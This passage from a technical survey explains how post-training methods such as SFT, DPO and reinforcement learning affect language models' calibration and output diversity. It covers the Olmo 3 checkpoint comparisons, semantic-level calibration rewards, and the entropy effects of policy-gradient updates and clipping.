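| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% to 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% to 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% to 74% |

On average, the change in weights added 0.131 to the calibration error and the chat format added 0.027. Accuracy rose in every pair, so the overconfidence did not come from lower accuracy.

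The chat format had a larger effect when the researchers asked a model whether a given answer was correct. The probability of "true" was 0.158 higher on average when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own earlier reply rather than as the user's suggestion. Presenting answers as the user's reduced the calibration error without retraining.

Developers may also be unintentionally rewarding overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a guess is never worse than abstaining. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many instruction-tuned models, with Mistral models an exception, put nearly all their probability on one option for almost every question. This concentration can remove most of the useful information in the probabilities.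 Raising the temperature would help such a model only if the tiny remaining differences, such as 0.999 versus 0.9999, still track accuracy.

### How training on tokens calibrates whole answers

By the cross-entropy argument given earlier, a model that fitted its training text perfectly would be calibrated, but no real model fits it perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of calibration that only requires pretraining to find the improvements that are easy for the network to learn.

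Consider all the questions on which a model has a semantic confidence of *c*, and suppose its top answer is right with frequency *a*. Now multiply the probability of every reply that expresses the top answer by $e^t$ and rescale. The average loss on the correct replies changes by

$$\Delta L(t) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^t) - a\,t$$

At *t* = 0 the slope of the loss is *c* − *a*, so some adjustment lowers the loss unless confidence equals accuracy. If the model is 70% confident but only 60% accurate, the best *t* is about −0.44, which lowers confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. The loss for a whole reply is the sum of its token losses, so training on single tokens already penalizes a badly calibrated answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence can lower its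 loss.

Pretraining presumably makes every easy improvement to the model, so a base model should be calibrated wherever the adjustment is easy to learn. Related theorems support this assumption in simpler settings, but nobody has proved it for language models.

Learning the adjustment is difficult because the network has to carry it out one token at a time. For each possible next token, let *g* be the probability that the reply will end up expressing the top answer if that token comes next. The network has to multiply the token's probability by $1 - g + g\,e^t$, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the prime minister example, suppose that replies beginning with "Henry" give the top answer 90% of the time and those beginning with "Herbert" give it 10% of the time. With *t* at −0.44, the factor is about 0.68 for "Henry" and 0.96 for "Herbert".

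The network therefore needs to estimate its own answer distribution before it writes the first word, but it doesn't need to identify the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a small circuit could make the adjustment if this estimate were available, although this doesn't prove that training would produce one.

The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in one word or a full sentence, because they can usually predict what kind of answer they will give. Training with RLHF, DPO or RLVR can break calibration because these methods don't minimize cross-entropy. SFT should tend to preserve it. Written reasoning can also break calibration, because a model that has to work through a hard maths problem can't predict its final answer at the start.

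### Testing the three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, and asked the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, for maths, written reasoning. Every prompt included five worked examples.

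Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were not better calibrated, so a weak model's probabilities can still match how often it is right. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions.

Many tuned models were overconfident. In the clearest comparison, the base version of Mistral-7B and its SFT version were fairly well calibrated, but the SFT version became much worse calibrated after DPO. This fits the theory, but it is only one line of models, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO without ruling it out. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a model trained with DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared, and that further fine-tuning designed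 for calibration reduced the error.

With written reasoning, base models became underconfident on maths. Tuned models were underconfident on the easier problems, from the primary-school set GSM8K, and overconfident on the harder ones. The underconfidence arises partly because accuracy is measured on the model's most common answer. Suppose that, on every problem, 60% of a model's reasoning texts reach the right answer. The most common answer is then always right, but its confidence is only 0.60. That confidence is accurate for a user who draws a single reply, which would be right 60% of the time.

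*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) complicates the third prediction. In models that read both images and text, reasoning usually made the token probabilities of the final answer less well calibrated, but it improved the calibration of agreement among sampled answers in all 16 comparisons. The two measures can differ because a single reasoning text doesn't show which answers other reasoning texts would lead to. These were not base models answering text questions, so the result doesn't directly contradict the theory, but it does show that reasoning doesn't make every measure of confidence less well calibrated.

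Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition itself. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights, to train each of five Qwen2.5 base models to state, without writing any reasoning, the answers it would give to a GSM8K problem. The models that learned to predict their own answer distributions closely were also well calibrated. Those that predicted poorly were mainly models asked to reason, along with the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This test supports the proposed mechanism most directly, because the condition does not involve correct answers but still predicts the calibration error. However, the test covers only one model family and one dataset.

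The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because pretraining text often contains the popular wrong answer. But Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options, so a question's format may matter as much as its subject.

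### Entropy over long texts

An essay has no single correct answer, but its probabilities can still be checked against human writing. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare two averages:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log q(y)], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)]$$

Here *q* is the model's distribution, *p* is the distribution of human text, *H* is the model's entropy, and *L* is its loss on human text. For a perfect model, *H* equals *L*. The model's text tends to become incoherent when *H* is higher than *L* and repetitive when *H* is lower.

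Cao and colleagues gave models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, stories and programs, and had them write up to 1,024 more. On human text, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly through the text. In text from base models, the entropy per token began close to that loss, then kept rising. A base model can therefore be well calibrated on short answers and still drift in a long reply as small errors build up.

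A simplified model explains why larger networks don't easily solve this. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, and a generator goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. With *m* training tokens, the chance of going off course at each step is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. If α is 1.5, as it roughly is for code, a thousand times more data cuts the chance by a factor of ten. If α is 1, as it roughly is for ordinary text, more data barely helps because it keeps adding new rare tokens.

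Measurements on four model families, with up to 72 billion parameters, roughly agree. A model ten times larger had about half the entropy error on code but only about 11% less on text. These results come from only three datasets, so they are weak evidence for the exact relationship with α.

Instruction tuning reduces the entropy, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little. But tuning also raised the loss on human text, as did lowering the temperature. The tuned models wrote more stable text by giving less probability to things people actually write, so an entropy that matches the loss doesn't show that tuning has restored the right distribution.

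Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to how much entropy its continuations would have, and it corrects the total entropy without increasing the loss. But it needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token. For 1,024 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is about 51 million predictors, which makes the procedure impractical.

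### Rewarding calibrated answers

Ordinary RLVR gives a wrong answer zero reward whether the model repeats it every time or gives it once. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward based on agreement among the model's eight replies to each question. A correct reply earns the fraction of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong reply earns the fraction that disagree.

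Suppose four replies are correct and four are wrong. Each correct reply earns a reward of 3/7, or 0.43. Each wrong reply earns 0.57 if all four give the same answer, and 1 if they all differ. Training therefore encourages the model to vary its wrong answers, so that agreement among replies becomes a sign that an answer is correct.

The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and three other datasets. Each cell shows the average ECE, followed by the average AUROC.

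| Model | Before this training | Correctness reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173, 0.747 | 0.186, 0.767 | 0.108, 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259, 0.788 | 0.258, 0.782 | 0.111, 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.743 | 0.206, 0.748 | 0.130, 0.805 |

The gains carried over to the datasets left out of training. They also appeared in 23 of 24 comparisons using four other ways of estimating confidence from samples. ECE was sometimes only slightly lower than with methods that train a model to state its confidence in words. The best of those methods had an average ECE of 0.122 for Qwen and 0.133 for Mistral.

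Yu and colleagues define confidence as $e^{-H}$, where *H* is the entropy over groups of answers, so their ECE figures aren't comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. The prime minister example, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, has a confidence of 0.45 by this definition.

Training with both rewards gives somewhat lower accuracy than training with the correctness reward alone. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 19% to 31% with the correctness reward alone and to 27% with both. Averaged over all four datasets, the difference was at most 2 percentage points. The agreement reward can't replace the correctness reward, because it doesn't directly reward a model with few correct answers for producing more. When the researchers used it alone, accuracy fell to about 3%.

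Comparing replies also takes a lot of computation. With 16 replies per question, a judge model has to make 16 judgments of whether a reply is correct and 120 of whether two replies agree. Replacing the agreement judgments with a simple measure of shared words changed the average ECE by less than 0.01 but lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06. The experiments cover only short factual answers, and a story or program would need a more capable judge.

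### Questions with many valid answers

Calibration against correctness limits how much probability a model should give to right and wrong answers, but not how it should divide probability among several right ones. Kadavath and colleagues mention an example, suggested by the AI researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100. There are 74, and a model that always answers 4 is right every time, as is a model that chooses evenly among all of them. If researchers group the replies into valid and invalid ones, both models give valid answers a probability of 1 and are perfectly calibrated.

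Grouping the replies by number instead would favour the repetitive model. Its top answer has a confidence of 1 and is always correct. The varied model's top answer is also correct, but has a probability of only 1/74, so the model looks extremely underconfident.

The agreement reward has a similar bias. Suppose all eight replies are valid, but five give one answer and three give another. Each majority reply gets a reward of 4/7 and each of the others gets 2/7, so training would push the model toward the answer it already gives more often.

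Adjusting the temperature to repair calibration can't change which valid answer a model prefers either. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) confirms that temperature only flattens or sharpens the model's existing preferences.

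## Where diversity is lost across training stages

Checkpoints saved between post-training stages can show when a model lost diversity, which comparing only the base model and the finished assistant can't. If a model writes varied stories after SFT and similar ones after DPO, the loss happened during DPO.

Comparing checkpoints doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, though, because developers usually change both at once. A loss of diversity at SFT could come from imitation itself or from the particular replies the model imitated. Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced, so DPO may remove little diversity only because SFT has already removed most of it.

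### Earlier attributions

The first careful comparison suggested that RLHF reduces diversity. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in both wording and meaning than after SFT, although they contradicted each other about as often. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

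In one study, researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models that followed general instructions. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long replies. They also didn't include a base model in the diversity comparison, so it can't show whether SFT had already removed more diversity than RLHF did.

In Kirk and colleagues' runs, a stronger KL penalty lowered diversity further, even though it should keep a model closer to its SFT version and so preserve more variety. The formula for the optimum would not normally predict this result. The runs may have stopped short of the optimum, as happened when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to answer 1 or 2.

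O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured every step of a controlled pipeline and separated the diversity of next-token predictions from that of whole outputs. The two can come apart. A model might pick one of 100 stories with its first token and have no choice after that, so its next-token entropy is almost always zero. Another might choose freely between two synonyms at every word and still tell only one story. SFT and reward-based training affected the two kinds of diversity differently. (A later section gives next-token entropies by stage.)

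On reasoning tasks, the evidence suggests that diversity is lost during SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT made a single attempt more likely to be correct, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct soon fell. Later reinforcement learning did not restore it. The studies in this section used different models, data and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the stages by how much diversity each one loses.

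### Three series from one base model

Olmo 3 allows a broader comparison because the Allen Institute for AI released three series of models built from the same base. The Think series reasons before it answers, and the Instruct series answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the six RL-Zero models, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarizing, maths, programming, story writing and questions about contested values.

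The researchers drew 16 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, deleted any reasoning text, and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average changes, as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Series | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

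The sampler settings don't explain losses this large. They lowered the base model's diversity by only 11% compared with its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to the data. Two models wrote the replies for Think, while Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. Think lost clearly more diversity than Instruct on 12 of the 15 tasks, about the same amount on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and less on the other two.

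Instruct's SFT began from Think's SFT checkpoint, not the base model, so the figure of −38 is easy to misread. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%. Imitation therefore doesn't always reduce a model's diversity. Skobelev and colleagues saw something similar when they trained overly concentrated models on people's survey answers. But no checkpoint was trained on the Instruct data directly from the base model, so we can't tell from this study how much diversity those data would remove on their own.

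DPO removed 37% of the diversity Instruct still had but only about 11% of what Think still had. The researchers suggest that Think lost little because it had little left to lose, but this explains the smaller percentage only if diversity has a minimum that Think had nearly reached. The preference pairs also differed, with Instruct's including longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

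RLVR then moved the two series in opposite directions, although both runs used the same method without a KL penalty. Diversity changed more on some datasets than on average. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points and RLVR lowered it by 37.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning can preserve most of a base model's diversity. These models lost the most diversity when summarizing news articles, but even there they kept 71% of the base model's. The type of reward mattered somewhat. A model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% on average, and one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

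But most RL-Zero models changed little in other respects. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models' high diversity may partly reflect how little they had learned.

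### Similar meanings in varied words

The losses in the table are in diversity of meaning. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the semantic score fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. But Think's wording became more varied on 10 of the tasks, and its average lexical score rose from 0.43 to 0.58. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think's lexical score rose from 0.24 to 0.74 while its semantic score fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

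Part of the rise in lexical diversity may come from base models repeating themselves within long texts, which lowers their count of distinct word sequences. The base models' lexical diversity scores were higher at a temperature of 1, which fits this explanation.

Karouzos and colleagues also converted the semantic similarities into an effective number of different replies, which is 1 if all 16 replies are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. It fell from 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final models, and was only 1.3 for Think on GSM8K. This number makes the loss easier to picture, but it isn't independent evidence of the loss because it is calculated from the same meaning vectors as the semantic score.

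Replies with similar vectors can still disagree. On PRISM, a classifier found more contradiction than agreement among Think's replies, but the reverse among Instruct's. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different opinions or incoherence.

### Switching off the reasoning

The Think models write out their reasoning and the Instruct models don't, so the format of the reply could have caused some of the difference in diversity between them. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning block, which made them answer immediately. They report that this recovered no diversity and conclude that the loss is in the weights.

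Their figures support this on most tasks but not on summarization. The table shows the final Think model's semantic diversity and, for summarization, how often a judge preferred its summaries to reference summaries.

| Task | Base diversity | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Judge's preference, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% and 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail news | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% and 50% |
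| XSum news | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% and 74% |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 | |

On Reddit posts, diversity returned almost to the base model's level. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from poor summaries, and the test can't separate this from variety a reader would want.

Suppressing the reasoning also puts the model in a format that its training didn't prepare it for. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. The result shows that users can't generally restore diversity by switching the reasoning off, but the experiment didn't test how the same model would have behaved if the developers had trained it on the same answers without reasoning.

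### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

Some loss of diversity does not harm the user. If a base model gives five different wrong answers to a maths problem and the tuned model gives none, the replies become more alike because the errors are gone. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity over all 16 replies and again over only the correct ones. If the second score falls nearly as much as the first, the model has narrowed its range of correct answers.

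The clearest contrast is between IFEval, which checks whether replies obey instructions such as a word limit, and HumanEval.

| Task and replies | Base | Final Instruct | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.195 |
| IFEval, correct only | 0.333 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| HumanEval, all | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.318 |
| HumanEval, correct only | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.032 |

By these figures, 91% of the loss of diversity on IFEval remains when only correct replies count, compared with 10% on HumanEval. The paper's summary gives 83% for IFEval, less than 10% for HumanEval, and 57% to 64% for maths. Instruction following leaves the content of a reply open, so a large loss among correct replies means the model has stopped producing many acceptable replies.

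The HumanEval figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems (14%) in any of its 16 attempts, and the measure requires at least two correct programs for the same problem. Its score of 0.123 therefore describes a few easy problems, while Instruct's covers nearly the whole set.

MBPP, another set of programming problems, gives a better comparison because the base model solved 54% of them at least once. The average structural difference between correct programs, where 0 means identical, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think, so post-training narrowed the range of working programs.

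One RL-Zero model did become much better at programming. It solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its overall semantic diversity was slightly higher than the base model's, but its correct programs had a diversity score of only 0.071, so the two measures need to be separated.

Diversity among correct answers also affects how much a user gains from majority voting, which means sampling several replies and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but barely changed Think's, which was already 93% and had less room to improve. The comparison is fairer on a set of algebra problems where Think without reasoning and an RL-Zero model each solved about 49%. There, voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were about twice as varied.

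### Larger models and a closer fit to the tuning data

If tuning data have a narrow range of content, a model that fits them better should produce less varied output. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that this explains an effect of model size. They compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, by asking for stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as main character, location and genre, and the diversity score is the average entropy of these labels.

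Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several stories in one reply, narrowed the gap with base models but didn't close it. With several stories per reply, Llama's diversity stayed roughly constant as size increased. West and Potts found that a larger Llama base model chose random numbers less evenly than a smaller one, so size doesn't increase every kind of variety in base models.

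Comparing released models can't show that size itself causes the differences in diversity, because developers may tune different sizes on different data. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models. The models with lower loss on held-out tuning data wrote less varied stories, and adding tuning examples reduced diversity further.

The most direct test changed only the variety of the data. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 short stories, using sets with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. After standard SFT, the variety of topics in the model's stories followed the variety in the set, as the theory of imitation predicts. They found the same pattern when they varied the kinds of narrator.

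### Preserving the range of subjects

Springer and colleagues use the same idea to design a remedy. They describe a reply *y* to a prompt *x* in terms of its content *z*, such as the topic and setting:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

*R* is the distribution of content, and *Q* is the distribution of texts that express a given piece of content. Developers want SFT to change *Q* so that the model writes better replies, but standard SFT also replaces *R* with the narrower distribution of content in the tuning data.

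The remedy keeps the two apart by writing *z* out as short tags. During pretraining, tags for topic, location and similar features precede each passage. During SFT, each example contains the prompt, the tags and the reply, but the loss almost always excludes the tags. The model therefore learns to write a reply that suits the tags without learning which tags are common in the tuning data. When the model is used, it writes its own tags and then a matching reply.

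| Story diversity | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Standard SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| With tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| With tags in training but not in use | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The tags closed 73%, 56% and 85% of the gap between standard SFT and the base model at the three sizes. Average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of those after standard SFT. The last row shows that the model has to write the tags to benefit from them.

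These small models only partly reproduce the size effect. Diversity after standard SFT hardly changed with size, although it fell further from the base level in the two larger models because their base versions were more varied. The remedy also requires pretraining with tags. Adding them only at SFT left diversity close to the level after standard SFT, so developers can't use the method to restore diversity in an existing model.

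### What the chat template contributes

A chat template surrounds each request with markers that show who is speaking. *The Price of Format*, by Yun and colleagues, gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests in the full template and as plain text. Replies to the plain text were more varied in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. In one example, 1,024 requests for a random news item produced overwhelmingly science stories with the template, but also produced sport, health and politics stories without it.

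The chat template's exact markers seem to matter less than the appearance of a conversation. Replacing the usual markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only modestly, and using just the words "user" and "assistant" still gave less diversity than the bare instruction. Asking a small Llama model to be creative within the template raised its diversity on one set of story prompts from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for plain text.

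Plain-text prompts may add variety because a model trained on chats treats a bare instruction as text to continue and ignores the request. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on the same data with and without the chat template, which helps to check this explanation.

| Format in training | Format in use | Story diversity | Factual-question diversity | IFEval score |
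|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Template | Plain text | 0.55 | 0.67 | 16% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 0.53 | 0.72 | 31% |

The model trained on the template followed instructions about half as often when the template was missing, so some of its extra variety probably came from replies that didn't follow the instructions. The model trained on plain text did not have this problem and was still more varied. Because the data and training method were the same, this is good evidence that the format itself affects variety.

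That effect varies by task. On two other sets of stories, training on plain text raised diversity by less than 10%, and the template gave more varied book recommendations. The diversity tests also leave out the Llama base model, so they don't show how much of the total loss of diversity the template explains.

### Weighing data, method and format

The data explanation has the strongest experimental support. Springer and colleagues varied only the range of topics, and the outputs changed with it. The Olmo 3 results fit this explanation, since SFT on two different datasets moved diversity in opposite directions. But Think and Instruct finished with nearly the same diversity, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data affect when a model loses diversity more than how much it has at the end. Two series are too few to establish this, particularly as one started from the other's SFT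 checkpoint.

The effect of the training method is harder to separate from a model's history. RLHF reduced the variety of summaries in Kirk and colleagues' study, but reinforcement learning reduced diversity little when applied to the Olmo 3 base model and slightly increased it in the Think model. These runs differed in their rewards, penalties and starting points. In OLMo-2, errors in sampling from a stated distribution rose at every training stage, so a stage's effect may also depend on which kind of variety researchers measure.

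Prompt format contributes to the loss of diversity, but in Jang and colleagues' tests with identical prompts, it mattered less than the change in weights. A chat template's effect also depends on training, because little in a base model's training links the template's markers to a particular style of answer.

A clearer test would use SFT to train several copies of the same base model on the same prompts, with replies from one, two or many teachers, and then apply identical DPO to each. Repeating the DPO runs with a second set of preference pairs would show whether Instruct's large drop in diversity during DPO came from the diversity it still had after SFT or from its preference pairs.

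## How training updates move probability between tokens

A training objective determines which output distribution would be best, but the distribution a model learns also depends on the updates made during training. How much each update changes the logits depends on the model's current probabilities. As a result, reinforcement learning tends to raise the probability of a likely answer more than that of an equally good but unlikely one, and DPO can raise the probability of an answer that appears in none of its training pairs.

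### Two correct answers and a wrong one

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the third earns 0. The expected reward is *J* = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes most algorithms for RLHF and RLVR, change the model in the direction that raises *J* fastest. For the softmax at a temperature of 1, raising the logit of answer *i* changes the probability of answer *j* at the rate

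$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = p_j\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_i)$$

where the bracket is 1 if *i* and *j* are the same answer and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each rate by the reward for answer *j* and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, and the wrong one has −0.8. Each logit changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10, 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06 and 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16. The more likely correct answer gains more because the model produces it more often, so training reinforces it more often.

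Adding these amounts to the logits changes the probabilities to 0.531, 0.306 and 0.164. The first answer was 1.67 times as likely as the second and is now 1.73 times as likely. If training repeats the calculation in very small steps until the wrong answer has a probability of 0.01, the correct answers end up at about 0.78 and 0.21. With the wrong answer at the same probability, the KL-regularized optimum would keep the correct answers' original ratio, giving them 0.62 and 0.37.

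Real training estimates the expected step from sampled replies. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write the change in the logits after sampling answer *k* as

$$\delta z = \alpha\,(e_k - p)$$

Here *p* is the list of probabilities, $e_k$ is a list with 1 for the sampled answer and 0 for the rest, and α is the learning rate times the advantage, apart from a correction for replies that an older version of the model wrote. If the model samples the second answer in the example, the logits change in proportion to −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, so the first answer loses probability even though it is correct. A run that happens to sample the second answer often enough early on can therefore end up favouring it.

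This may explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with two equally rewarded numbers mostly settled on one of them. The expected step would favour the number more likely under the base model, but random sampling could lead to the other instead. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the KL penalty in those runs should have opposed the drift.

### When an update lowers entropy

An update can raise or lower entropy depending on which token it reinforces. Wang and colleagues first consider a small increase ε in one token's logit, with the others left alone. The entropy *H*, in nats, then changes by about

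$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, p_k\,(H + \ln p_k)$$

Raising a token's probability lowers the entropy if that probability is above $e^{-H}$ and increases the entropy if it is below. In the three-answer example, *H* is 1.03 and the threshold is 0.36. Raising the first answer's probability from 0.5 therefore lowers the entropy, while raising the second's from 0.3 increases it. Reducing the third answer's probability from 0.2 also lowers the entropy.

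A real update moves all the logits at once. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express the general condition as a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ln p,\ \delta z)$$

Entropy falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. In the example, the covariance for the expected step is 0.032, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.032 nats. The actual fall is 0.035 nats. The difference comes from small higher-order terms that the formula omits.

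If rewards were unrelated to the tokens, this covariance would average zero as long as the model trained on replies it had just generated. Wang and colleagues prove this for GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. Cui and colleagues found that in practice the covariance was positive for most of training and highest near the start. They interpret this as a sign of good calibration. A calibrated model's likely answers are right more often, so they earn more reward, and reinforcing them concentrates the distribution. Part of the entropy loss is therefore an ordinary result of learning which answers are correct.

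Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy and accuracy. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming problems, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They describe the relation as

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where *R* is accuracy on test problems, *H* is the average next-token entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each run. If *a* were 0.1 and *b* were 0.6, accuracy would be 33% at an entropy of 1 nat, 44% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. The last figure is a ceiling, because entropy can't go below zero.

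The curves fit closely, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the models trade entropy for reward. The fit alone can't show this, because accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if the loss of entropy didn't cause the gain in accuracy. The ceiling also depends on the algorithm. When Cui and colleagues restrained the updates on the tokens that contributed most to the covariance, entropy stayed higher and the models did better on maths than with ordinary training.

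### Clipping and random rewards

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO, which developed from it, both reuse each batch of replies for several updates. GRPO computes a reply's advantage by comparing its reward with those of other replies to the same prompt. Both algorithms limit how far the updates can move the model from the version that wrote the replies. For each token, they compute

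$$\rho = \frac{\text{current probability}}{\text{probability when the reply was written}}$$

With common settings, clipping stops a token with a positive advantage from contributing to the update once ρ exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage once ρ falls below 0.8.

The limits mainly affect unlikely tokens, even though they look symmetrical. A token that started at a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08. A token that started at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, after its logit has risen by only 0.18 relative to the others. Compared with unclipped training, the upper limit therefore lowers entropy by restricting increases in the probability of rewarded unlikely tokens, while the lower limit raises entropy by restricting further decreases for penalized ones. *CE-GPPO* (2025) likewise reports that most tokens outside the limits have low probabilities, and that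 updates to the rewarded ones would have slowed the loss of entropy.

Random rewards isolate the effect of clipping on entropy because they contain no information about which replies are good. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with random rewards, the unclipped part of the expected entropy change is zero to a first approximation. In the paper's experiments with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Removing the upper limit while keeping the lower one raised entropy.

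Park and colleagues' proof treats every logit as a separate parameter, which isn't true of a real network. To test whether the result still holds, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for one update, copied its complete state, and changed only the clipping in the next update, so any difference in entropy had to come from clipping. Clipping at the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0005, and clipping at the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0016.

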